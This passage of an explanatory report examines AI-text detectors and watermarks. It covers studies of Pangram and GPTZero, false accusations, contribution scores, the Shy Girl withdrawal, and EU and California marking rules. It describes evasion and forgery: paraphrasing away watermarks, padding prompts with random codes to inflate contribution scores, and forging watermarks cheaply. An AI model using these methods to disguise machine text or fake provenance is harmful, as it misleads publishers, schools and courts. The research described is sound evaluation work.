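Allaham and Diakopoulos tested two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on two sets of texts and got very different results. Both detectors correctly classified all 400 texts in a prepared collection, half human-written and half machine-written. The second set was 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Each detector classified about 30% of these as human-written, and their results differed on 19 articles. People may have written some of the articles, so the true miss rates could be lower, but this test is closer to what a publisher or court would face because the articles weren't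 prepared for testing.

Detection rates also depend on the prompt. In a smaller version of their experiment, Nakajima and Mizuno used detectors trained on output from the same model they were judging. These caught a median of 97% of rewrites when the model rebuilt an abstract from bullet points, but only 76% when it was asked to improve the abstract's clarity and coherence. A company that tests its detector on text generated from scratch will therefore report a higher rate than a school should expect for essays that students drafted themselves and had a model polish. Rewriting machine-written text also lowers the detection rate.

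Short passages are harder to judge than long ones. NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI research conference, had ChatGPT generate ten papers and ran the detector Pangram on them. Pangram flagged every stretch when the papers were divided into stretches of 250 to 350 words. It flagged 91% on average when the stretches were about 100 words long, and 62% when they were about 50. A company's accuracy figure for whole documents is therefore a poor guide to how well its detector would judge the three paragraphs that a website copied from the novelist.

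Results also vary by subject and by detector. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, Pangram missed 45% of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that an open version of Pangram and the free detector Binoculars each caught about 72% of the fully machine-written texts in a standard test collection, but differed widely on texts that people and models had written together.

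Most detectors are better at recognizing a chatbot's style than machine writing in general. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven detectors, three commercial and four free, and found Pangram the most accurate. It tested them on text from chat models and from the base models those were built on. A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the extra training that makes it a helpful assistant. When both kinds of model continued the same openings, Pangram flagged 98.5% of the chat models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

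Few novelists use base models, so this gap affects detection little today. But it supports the objection that better models aren't necessarily harder to detect. It also means a company could make its models much harder to detect by training them to write less like assistants.

### People writing in a second language

Detectors earned much of their bad reputation in 2023. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July, about six months after releasing it, because of its low accuracy. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) summarizes the best-known evidence of bias, which Weixin Liang and colleagues published the same month. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. When the researchers had an AI system revise the essays, the rate fell to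 11.6%.

Schnell cautions that these figures describe the detectors of 2023 and may not apply to current ones. In the admissions essays, Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero had a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test, which suggests that the figures don't apply to it. GPTZero gave them free access to its software, but they ran the comparison themselves, and the essays were real ones by the kind of writers who had most reason to worry about being wrongly flagged.

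In 2025, GPTZero confidently labeled at least one essay as AI for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic applicants. Its error rates for the two groups were similar before ChatGPT, which suggests that most of this gap reflects a real difference in AI use. A ban on AI can therefore affect non-native speakers more even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT was released. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged a quarter, and four simple tests of word predictability flagged nearly all.

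The researchers, one of whom works for the editing company, also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. If non-native English caused the false positives, the corrections should have reduced them. The false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, but Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The detectors evidently react to style differently, and a single bias against non-native speakers doesn't explain the results. The study had no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't show whether non-native speakers fared worse overall.

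The problem is worse in languages that few developers have considered. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of the human-written passages and generally rated human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. Another group of detectors wrongly flagged only around 1% of human writing when their thresholds were set using Kazakh texts, but they then missed much of the machine-written text. A novelist who writes in a language other than English therefore can't rely on a detector's low error rate in English.

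### The case against detectors in universities

Karr and colleagues argue that universities shouldn't punish anyone based on a detector score alone. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, revise published abstracts to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of the revised abstracts, depending on when the original appeared, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. They point out that a student who wrote an essay and then asked a chatbot to polish it could face the same accusation as one who asked for the whole essay, while a student who disguised machine writing could escape accusation.

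The conclusion is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that detectors often flag students for permitted editing. The prompt asked for rewriting, not just grammar corrections, and many universities would consider such rewriting a breach of their rules. Pangram correctly detected that a model had reworked these texts, but that result doesn't prove that the student hadn't written the original.

Karr and colleagues also worry that detectors treat academic subjects unequally. Among abstracts published between 2023 and 2025, Pangram flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. They acknowledge that these flags aren't confirmed errors, because some of the writers may have used AI. Older abstracts in their study suggest that most of the flags are correct. If theologians' ordinary style misled Pangram a quarter of the time, it should have flagged about 20 of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013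 to 2015, but it flagged none. Either theologians now use AI more than chemists do, or their writing has changed since ChatGPT in ways that confuse the detector.

Abandoning detectors wouldn't end false accusations, because readers form their own suspicions. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 essays. Measured against GPTZero's labels, the officers' AUROC was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought were machine-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. Applicants can in principle appeal against a detector's result, but they can't contest a reader's suspicion that nobody tells them about.

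### How many flags are wrong?

A false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of accusations are wrong. That share also depends on how many of the tested texts are machine-written:

share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

Here f is the false positive rate, d is the detection rate, and p is the share of texts that a machine wrote.

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts, of which machines wrote 1,000. The table shows the results three detectors would give. The second has the rates of the 23 detectors in Nakajima and Mizuno's study on the hardest model, and the third has Pangram's rates from the same study.

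| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 98.6% | 11.9% | 986 | 1,071 | 52% |
| 68% | 0.02% | 680 | 2 | 0.3% |

The second detector catches the most machine-written manuscripts, but people wrote more than half of the 2,057 manuscripts it flags. It catches 36 more machine-written manuscripts than the first detector, but wrongly flags 981 more human-written ones. A publisher that intends to reject every flagged manuscript should choose the third detector, even though it misses 320 machine-written manuscripts.

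The first detector looks reasonable here because one manuscript in ten is machine-written. If the figure were one in 100, the detector would correctly flag 95 manuscripts and wrongly flag 99, so slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong. A flag is more likely to be correct when there is already good reason for suspicion, such as an editor finding a chatbot's reply left in the text of a novel.

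The same calculation applies to a verdict of "human." If Muse-Glimmer wrote all 1,000 of the machine-written manuscripts and Pangram missed 79.8% of them, about 8% of the manuscripts it called human would still be machine-written. Before the test, 10% of all the manuscripts were machine-written, so a clean result would do little to help the novelist prove authorship.

### The NeurIPS rejections

In 2026, the NeurIPS conference allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes to the text in position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The organizers ran the detector Pangram on the 969 position papers submitted and rejected 178 of them, or 18.4%, without review.

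Pangram's default setting gave 28.2% of the papers a score of 100%, meaning that it flagged every stretch of text. The organizers worried that a long stretch could get a flag because of a few machine-written sentences, so they switched to stretches of about 100 words. They then used these rules:

| Pangram score | Other evidence required | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 |
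| 80% or more | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several papers alone with at least one scoring this high | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or didn't say | 22 |

Even if all 969 papers had been entirely human-written, a false positive rate below about 0.1% would have caused less than one wrongful rejection on average. A rate of 1% could have caused nearly ten.

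The screening probably met the stricter standard for papers written without any AI. NeurIPS cites internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, and Nakajima and Mizuno later measured 0.02% for the same version. The screening also required flags on at least half of a paper's text, so one mistake by the detector wasn't enough to fail a paper. The organizers also ran Pangram on 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and none scored 50% or more. That result alone could not rule out an error rate of 1 or 2%, but it agrees with the larger tests.

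It is harder to tell how many rejected authors had used AI only in ways the rules allowed. The organizers had GPT-5.5 edit ten passages of about 100 words, each from a different older paper, in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted edits, such as proofreading and light copy-editing, but it did flag passages that the model had written or substantially changed.

Ten passages are too few to show whether the detector's false positive rate for lightly edited papers is low enough. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the ten. If 300 authors had used a chatbot only for permitted editing, the rate would have to be under 3% to keep wrongful rejections among them below nine, or about 5% of the 178.

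NeurIPS allowed the researchers behind another 123 papers, which scored between 80 and 90%, to submit a version history with the text before and after they used AI, to show that they had followed the rules. Authors could not ordinarily appeal the 178 rejections, so those whose drafts would have exposed a mistake had no regular way to present them.

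## Measuring how much of a text is a person's own

Suppose a detector labels chapters by two novelists "mixed." One novelist wrote the whole chapter and had a chatbot polish the prose. The other typed a short request and changed a few words of the reply. Both labels are accurate, because both chapters contain human and machine wording, but they don't show that the first novelist owns most of their chapter and the second owns almost none of theirs.

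An "AI" label can also be ambiguous, because detectors sometimes give it to human drafts that a model has only polished. To help settle ownership, software would have to distinguish between kinds of AI use or measure how much of the text came from the person, and researchers have tried both.

### Polished peer reviews

Some scientific conferences let reviewers use AI to polish their assessments of submitted papers, but not to write them. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested whether detectors could enforce such a rule. They started with 3,499 reviews from conferences held between 2013 and 2017, before chatbots could have helped. They had language models polish these reviews, expand key points taken from them, or write new reviews of the same papers. The resulting collection has 50,156 reviews.

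The table shows how often two commercial detectors labeled text "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it, and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

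Both detectors usually told polishing from generation. Saha and colleagues still conclude that conferences can't enforce the rule, because a 3% error rate is too high for accusations of misconduct. They calculate that a conference with 75,000 reviews could wrongly accuse 2,250 reviewers. That figure assumes every reviewer wrote a review and had AI polish it, but the conclusion also holds under milder assumptions. Out of 10,000 reviewers, 4,500 might use no AI, 4,500 might have a model polish their reviews and 1,000 might have a model write them. Pangram would then correctly flag about 970 reviews and wrongly flag about 140, so about one accusation in eight would be false.

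The risk also depended on which model polished the text. Pangram labeled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model. For GPTZero, the figures were 1.3% and 9.2%. The chatbot a novelist uses to correct a draft could therefore affect whether a detector labels it "AI", though it doesn't affect who owns the draft.

The detectors' results differed more on the other labels. Pangram labeled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human," while GPTZero labeled 10.5% of them human and most of the rest "mixed." The two companies' detectors could easily label the first novelist's chapter differently.

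Saha and colleagues consider reviews that a model expanded from key points to be a mix of human and AI writing, and they object that Pangram labels over 90% of them "AI." For copyright, "AI" may be the better description. The key points averaged 163 words and the finished reviews 679, so the model supplied most of the wording, and a reviewer's key points are largely ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Similarly, if a chatbot turned a novelist's list of plot points into a chapter four times as long, most of the chapter's sentences would have no human author.

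Even a request for polishing can produce new material. The models sometimes added technical points that the reviewer hadn't made, especially when the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. A novelist who asks for smoother prose could likewise get back a new image or line of dialogue and honestly believe they had written it.

Ordinary grammar software affected the labels less. When the researchers accepted every Grammarly suggestion on 100 human-written reviews, Pangram labeled 89 of the results "Human," 11 "Mixed" and none "AI." However, using a commercial program to evade detectors could make detection more likely. After one such program rewrote some polished reviews, GPTZero labeled 65.6% of them "AI," up from 3%.

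### Which sentences count as machine-written?

People who write with a chatbot often go back and forth with it many times. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded 99 people writing essays and scientific texts in an editor with a built-in language model that could continue or revise a passage on request. The editor logged every prompt and edit, so the researchers could trace where each word came from. They discarded texts if the writer had pasted in more than 60 characters from elsewhere, which left 362 texts, including 95 written without AI.

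The texts averaged 459 words, about half of them machine-written, and switched between human and machine wording about 23 times, or roughly once every 20 words. A 100-word stretch would typically contain several switches, so a detector that gave the stretch a single label could not be right about all of it.

Dycke and colleagues also found that researchers use the term "AI-generated text" in incompatible ways. They identified five definitions in earlier work and added two. The table includes four of the seven and gives each detector's F1 score and false positive rate on the same collection of texts. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that catches 90% of machine-written texts but is wrong in half of its flags scores 0.64.

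| What should get a flag | F1, Pangram | F1, GPTZero | False positives, Pangram | False positives, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text that is at least half machine-written | 0.93 | 0.91 | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| A sentence that is at least half machine-written | 0.85 | 0.87 | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| A machine-written sentence that answers the prompt directly or contains a key idea | 0.44 | 0.45 | 56.1% | 50.0% |
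| A machine-written sentence, unless the person asked only for polishing | 0.25 | 0.26 | 60.1% | 54.3% |

Both detectors were good at finding texts that were mostly machine-written, but poor at finding sentences that broke a rule about how people may use AI. This is unsurprising, because the detectors don't receive the prompts, and a finished sentence doesn't show whether its author asked the model to fix the grammar or to come up with an argument. Some of the false positives arose because the researchers counted a "mixed" label as "AI." For example, if a detector correctly labeled a 40% machine-written text as mixed, that counted as a false positive.

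None of these definitions matches US copyright law. The exception for polishing comes closest, because it resembles the Copyright Office's distinction between assisting an author and replacing one. A rule about key ideas would be misleading because it would allow a machine-written description of a lamp that adds nothing to the plot, even though nobody owns the description's wording.

The 50% cutoff has no legal meaning either, since a novelist who wrote 40% of a text can own that 40%. But the choice of cutoff greatly affects how accurate a detector appears. When Dycke and colleagues tested a simple surprisal-based detector, its F1 changed between cutoffs of 10% and 50% by at least 0.07 on every collection and by as much as 0.8 on one.

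### A score for human contribution

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a number instead of a label. Their score measures how much easier a text is to predict for someone who has the prompt:

contribution = 1 − (surprisal of the output given the prompt ÷ surprisal of the output without it)

A language model adds up the surprisal of every token in the output, first without the prompt and then with it. If the total is 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6.

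The reasoning is that the person supplied whatever information made the text more predictable. Suppose the novelist tells a chatbot to end a sentence with "salt." Without that instruction, "salt" might have a probability of one in a thousand, for a surprisal of 6.9. With it, the probability might be 90% and the surprisal 0.1, so the novelist gets nearly all the credit. A prompt that contains a finished draft makes most of the polished version predictable and scores high. "Write me a ghost story" does much less to make the output predictable, so it should score lower.

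Xie and colleagues published the score at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026. In their tests, it fell as the person supplied less, from a full draft to polish, to a summary, to a title, to only a subject. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, later reproduced that order with 30 news articles and got average scores of 0.85, 0.71, 0.54 and 0.49. Xie and colleagues also found that asking the model to use rare words or imitate human style did little to raise the score, and that the score matched human judgments of which text contained more human contribution in 96% of 1,500 pairs.

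The 96% agreement between the judges and the scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Xie and colleagues used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and they gave the judges the same definition of contribution that the score was built on. The agreement therefore shows that the formula matches that definition in fairly clear cases, but not that the definition is right.

Anyone who has only the finished text, as readers of a novel do, can't calculate the score. Xie and colleagues offer an estimate of the minimum human contribution for such cases:

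minimum contribution = 1 − (threshold ÷ average surprisal per token)

The threshold is a fixed number for each model, for example 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B. The estimate therefore depends only on average surprisal, as the simplest detectors do, and has the same weakness. At that threshold, the US Constitution, with an average surprisal of 0.67, would score 0.18, and GPT-4's passage about a capybara, with an average of 2.20, would score 0.75. Those averages came from a different model, so the actual scores would differ somewhat, but the formula would probably still attribute more of the capybara passage than of the Constitution to people.

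### Eight meaningless codes

Amin and colleagues found that they could easily inflate the score by putting random codes such as "PX-7A9-A11" in a prompt and telling the model to copy them into its article. A code like this is almost impossible to predict without the prompt but almost certain with it, so it earns nearly full credit while adding nothing to the article.

To isolate the effect, they had seven models write 300 news articles each and added eight codes to the end of every article. They then scored each article twice without changing its text, once with the codes in the prompt and once without. Including the codes in the prompt raised the scores of all 2,100 articles, by an average of 32 to 51 points out of 100, depending on the model. For one model, the average rose from 17 to 68. In a second test, the codes also raised the scores of all 600 scientific abstracts.

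The trick also worked in ordinary use. When the researchers gave one model only a title and eight codes to work into the article, the results averaged 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the title alone and 0.71 for prompts that supplied a summary of the article.

This happens because the score is a weighted average of the scores of a text's parts, and each part's weight is its share of the total surprisal. Amin and colleagues give the example of an article whose main text has a surprisal of 400 units and a score of 0.40. Adding codes with a surprisal of 100 and a score of 0.95 changes the overall score to:

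(0.8 × 0.40) + (0.2 × 0.95) = 0.51

A few short strings can therefore count for as much as several paragraphs. A novelist who invents a dozen unusual place names and lists them in the prompt could get a lot of credit for them, but would get little for typing "She held her breath and waited," because most of those words are easy to predict.

The attack has limits. Strange codes are conspicuous in a news article, and subtler changes raised the score much less. Requiring two rare words, for example, added only about three points. Codes also didn't raise the score of a polished human draft, because it was already high. Software could ignore anything that looks like a code, but Amin and colleagues reply that such a filter would also remove real contributions, such as names and measurements. Their tests show that the score measures how much of the prompt's information reappears in the text, whether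 or not that information matters, but not that the score is usually far off for people who aren't trying to cheat.

### Who wrote the prompt?

The score also assumes that the person wrote the prompt. One novelist might spend a month working out a detailed outline, while another might get the same outline from a second chatbot in a minute and paste it in. If the resulting chapters were also identical, any method that relies only on the prompt and the chapter would give both novelists the same score.

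Amin and colleagues use this to prove a limit. Suppose the novelist's true contribution is 0.8 if they wrote the outline and 0 if a machine did. A method that answers 0.8 is perfectly right in one case and wrong by 0.8 in the other. The safest answer is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 in both. In general:

worst-case error ≥ (highest possible contribution − lowest possible contribution) ÷ 2

A better language model can't reduce this error, because the evidence is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the prompt. The error also grows with the quality of the prompt, since a detailed outline makes the person's contribution look large even if a machine wrote it.

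The proof concerns only the worst case. If few novelists paste in machine-written outlines, the score could still be accurate on average, which might be enough for a researcher studying thousands of books. But a court has to decide about one novelist, who may have a financial reason to lie, so it would need evidence of where the prompt came from, such as drafts and logs.

### Contribution and control

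Xie and colleagues caution that their score doesn't measure creativity or authorship, but it matches US copyright law in the easiest cases. A novelist who submits a finished chapter to an AI for proofreading would score high and own the chapter, while a novelist who asks it for a ghost story would score lower and would not own the story.

In the test with 30 articles, prompts that named only a subject still averaged 0.49. Knowing that an article is about a flood makes words like "water" and "river" easier to predict, which raises the score. Under copyright law, the subject is an idea, and a person who supplies only that owns none of the sentences. A score of 0.49 therefore can't mean that the user owns 49% of the text.

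The score is also an average for the whole text, while ownership can change from one sentence to the next. Amin and colleagues recommend reporting how much each passage adds to the total, which would be more useful in a copyright dispute. This breakdown could identify sentences that the model copied from the prompt. It would help less with a prompt that specifies the content of every sentence but not the wording, like the one about Anna's cup and the six o'clock train. Those sentences would probably get intermediate scores, and a judge would still have to decide whether such detailed directions amount to control over the expression.

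Editing causes another problem. If the novelist rewrites a sentence the model returned, the new words aren't in the original prompt. Someone who scored the finished chapter against that prompt alone would find those words surprising and attribute them to the machine, even though they are the words the novelist most clearly owns. Avoiding this mistake would require a record of the edits.

### Judging control by predictability

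Huang, Yew and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Copyrighting Generative AI Co-Creations*, suggest measuring control more directly. The Copyright Office told Kris Kashtanova that it is "not possible to predict what Midjourney will create ahead of time," and it has raised similar objections to other AI-generated pictures. Huang and colleagues reason that if unpredictability counts against a claim, artists could support theirs by showing that the output was predictable.

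They note that output can be predictable because the software returns the same result every time or because the artist foresaw what it would look like, and that either can be true without the other. They propose that creative software keep a history of prompts and versions, and record how random its settings were and whether it chose a likely or an unlikely option. The software could also stop before making a random choice and let the artist decide.

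Repeatable output is poor evidence of human authorship because the model still determines the sentences. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that predictability can even count against a copyright claim. Rural Telephone Service lost its case over its telephone book because alphabetical order was the expected way to list names.

The contribution score avoids part of this problem because it compares the text's surprisal with and without the prompt. Suppose a passage of clichés has a surprisal of 42 units without the prompt and 40 with it. The passage is highly predictable, but the prompt lowers its surprisal by only 2 units, so the prompt's contribution score is about 0.05.

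An artist's expectations are closer to what the Office means by control. Somebody who can describe a picture in detail before the software produces it has evidently made some decisions about it. The test works less well for text, because a novelist who could predict a sentence word for word could have typed it. Predicting only the sentence's meaning shows control over the idea but not the wording. People can also predict text they had no part in creating, as when they ask a chatbot for the opening of the US Constitution.

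Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, rejects both the amount of manual work and the right to make the final selection as measures of authorship. Cao argues that a person can be the author only if their judgment and reasons shape the work as it develops, including by rejecting the direction the AI system suggests, though this alone is not sufficient. A novelist who argues with a chatbot for weeks about a character's motives might qualify, while one who picks the best of forty drafts might not. US copyright law is stricter about wording, so the first novelist could have a good reason for every turn in the plot and still not own the sentences the chatbot wrote.

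## Other evidence of who wrote a text

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, on suspicion that AI had written much of it. Mia Ballard had published the book herself in February 2025. Hachette bought the rights, released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for the spring. It canceled the American edition and stopped selling the British one, which had sold about 1,800 printed copies.

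Readers had complained about the prose for months. A YouTube critic spent more than two and a half hours going through it line by line, and in January Max Spero, the head of Pangram, posted a 78% result from his company's detector. According to *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, in the newsletter SHuSH, the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy tracked down the British text and had Pangram scan it. That scan returned 78.4%, and two other services agreed. McIlroy took the story to *The New York Times*, which ran its own analysis with several detection tools and found "gaps in logic" and too many melodramatic adjectives (quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books*). Hachette pulled the book a day after the newspaper contacted it.

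Ballard told the *Times* that she hadn't used AI. She said that an acquaintance she had paid to edit the self-published edition had secretly used AI on it, and that she was pursuing legal action. She was still denying the accusation in November, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese account of a *WIRED* report.

Hachette said it had reviewed the text thoroughly and at length. SHuSH doubts this because the decision came so soon after the newspaper's call. But the accusations had been public for at least two months by then, so the company could have started its review before the call.

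### What Hachette needed to find out

The newsletter The Drey Dossier noticed that the address of a book piracy site appears repeatedly in the text of Pangram's public scan, so Spero had apparently tested a pirated copy. A few web addresses are unlikely to make most of a novel look machine-written. McIlroy's scan gave nearly the same figure, but it is an independent check only if his file came from a different source. In a lawsuit, Hachette would have to show that the scanned file matched the book it had published.

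Even a perfect scan would not show who used the AI. Ballard's explanation could produce the same 78% share of flagged passages if the editor had a chatbot rewrite most of the book. But Pangram rarely labels text "AI" when a model has only polished it, so her explanation requires heavy rewriting. The obvious test is to compare the manuscript sent to the editor with the one that came back.

Hachette also had to consider its contract. According to *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, an article in the newsletter Counter Craft, a spokeswoman told the *Times* that the company requires submissions to be original to their authors and asks authors to disclose any use of AI. A warranty is a promise that something is true, and a false one is usually a breach of contract even if the person who made it believed it. If Ballard warranted that every sentence was her own, an editor's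 secret use of a chatbot could put her in breach, but if Hachette only asked whether she had used AI, she could have honestly answered "no". SHuSH's writer didn't know whether Hachette had asked her before buying the book.

An AI detector could give the same score, say 78%, to two novels with very different copyright protection. If an author writes a complete novel and an editor has a chatbot reword it, the author still owns the copyright in the original manuscript and in whatever expression survives in the new version, possibly including a detailed sequence of events. If a chatbot writes the novel from a short outline, a publisher that buys the rights gets very little it could enforce in the United States.

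In Britain, the reworded sentences might have an owner under section 9(3), the rule for works with no human author. But that owner could well be the editor, who entered the prompts, so a publisher would want a signed transfer from the editor as well as the author.

Hachette could decide that the book had become a liability without resolving any of this. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, told Publishers Weekly (2026) that limits on AI use tend to reflect "a market position rather than purely an ethical principle." A publisher can reasonably avoid a book that its customers distrust, but its decision is poor evidence of how the author wrote the book and even weaker evidence of who owns the text.

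### Green words and red words

Detectors like Pangram infer machine authorship from style. A watermark doesn't depend on style, because the company running the model adds a hidden statistical pattern as the model writes. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known method for text in 2023. It adds two steps to the usual process of choosing a token:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" part and a "red" part. Anyone with the key can recreate the same split later.
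2. It raises the probabilities of the green tokens, then draws one token as usual.

The model continues "The dog chased" with "cat" (probability 0.659), "ball" (0.242) or "car" (0.099). If "ball" is green this time and the other two are red, a typical setting, which multiplies the odds of green tokens by about 7.4, raises the probability of "ball" to 0.70 and lowers that of "cat" to 0.26. After a different word, "cat" might be green. Readers see nothing odd, because "The dog chased the ball" is a good sentence.

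People don't know which words are green, so they use them only as often as chance predicts. To test a text, the software counts the green tokens and computes:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The numerator is how far the green count exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is how much that count typically varies by chance. If half the vocabulary is green and each word is one token, a person's 200-word passage should contain about 100 green words. A passage with 140 has a z of 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. Chance would produce a score that high in roughly one in 100 million passages.

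Researchers can calculate a watermark test's false positive rate, even for writers in a second language. This is a great advantage over ordinary detectors, whose rates they have to estimate from tests on human writing. The calculation assumes that each token is an independent trial, so the software should count a repeated phrase only once.

The watermark is weak where the model has little choice of words. If a model gives a red token a 99% probability of coming next, the same setting lowers that probability only to 93%. A chatbot reciting the US Constitution would therefore leave almost no pattern.

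Short passages from the novelist's ghost story are a bigger problem. "She held her breath and waited" has six words, and all six would be green by chance in one of every 64 human sentences of that length. Editing also weakens the pattern. If the novelist rewrote half of the 200-word passage, the expected number of green words would fall from 140 to 120 and z to 2.8, a score that about one human passage in 400 would reach. The score would often fall further, because each split depends on the previous token, so replacing one word also changes the split used to test the next.

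### Google's live trial

Google uses a different method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini chatbot. Sumanth Dathathri, Abigail See and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. The software chooses each token through a tournament instead of raising the odds of certain tokens. It draws several candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word such as "cat" may enter more than once. A secret key and the preceding words determine a random score for each candidate in each round. The candidate with the higher score in each pair advances, and the software outputs the final winner.

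The chosen tokens therefore have higher scores than chance would give them. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and checks their average. At least in the version Google built to preserve quality, each token is chosen exactly as often as it would be without the scoring, when averaged over all the possible random scores.

To test whether users noticed the watermark, Google sent a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and compared user ratings across nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates each differed between the two groups by no more than about 0.02 percentage points, which is well within chance variation.

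The trial is good evidence that a popular product can watermark its text without making users less satisfied. It measured satisfaction with fresh responses, so it doesn't show whether the watermark survives a novelist's revisions. Google's researchers acknowledge that detection is weaker for factual answers, where the model has few alternative wordings, and for text that someone has thoroughly rewritten or translated.

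### Watermarks and ownership

Suppose the novelist writes a story in English and has Gemini translate it into French. The watermark could run through every page because Gemini chose every French word, but the novelist would still have a copyright claim through the English story. A strong watermark therefore doesn't rule out a strong claim, and someone checking the watermark would need the English manuscript to know the novelist had one.

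A watermark can also be forged. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed that, for less than $50, an attacker could query a model and learn enough about some watermarks to write text that passed as watermarked. A rival trying to discredit a novelist could in principle circulate a doctored copy of a chapter, so it is important to test a file whose origin is known, as it was for *Shy Girl*.

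The lack of a watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote a text. Some models don't add one, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computer can usually turn it off. A test for Google's watermark won't find another company's, because each watermark needs its own key to detect. Paraphrasing the text with a second model can also remove the watermark. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built an accurate text watermark but was hesitant to release it, partly for this reason and partly because it might stigmatize people who use AI to write in a second language.

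### Laws that require marking

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way so that software can recognize it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, for new systems. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed on in May gave systems already on the market until December 2.

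Under the Act, a provider could attach a label to the file or keep a log of its outputs instead of using a watermark. But the label is lost when somebody copies the words into another document, so for prose a watermark or a log is more likely to be useful as evidence.

The marking requirement doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. If a system only corrects the spelling in a novelist's paragraph, the paragraph needs no mark, and the novelist owns it anyway. It is less clear whether the exception covers a translation, because it keeps the meaning but replaces all the words.

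Article 50 also requires publishers to tell readers when text is AI-generated, but only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule therefore doesn't cover an ordinary horror novel or a newspaper article that an editor has properly checked.

Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer a free tool for checking them. Neither requirement covers text. Separate duties begin for large online platforms in January 2027 and for camera makers in 2028.

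Neither law changes who owns a text. A novelist who removes a European watermark by rewriting every sentence may have a stronger copyright claim afterward, because the new wording is the novelist's own.

### Eleven drafts and a notebook

Records of the writing process can also be evidence of who wrote a text. They differ a lot in what they can establish and how easy they are to fake.

| Record | What it can establish | Who holds it | How it can mislead | What it exposes |
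|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and notes | That a plot or a sentence existed at an earlier stage | The author and anyone who received a copy | The author may have discarded some, and a model can write drafts and notes too | Abandoned material, confidential sources |
| Edit history | When each passage entered a document and how it changed | The author and often the word processor's maker | It misses work done elsewhere, and the author can retype machine text | Working hours, deleted passages |
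| Keystroke record | That the text arrived key by key, at a certain pace | The author and the recording tool's maker | A person can copy from another screen, or a program can type | Every false start and private aside |
| Provider log | Which prompts a user sent and what the model returned | The user and the AI company | It covers one account, and users can delete chats | Unrelated conversations about health, money or work |

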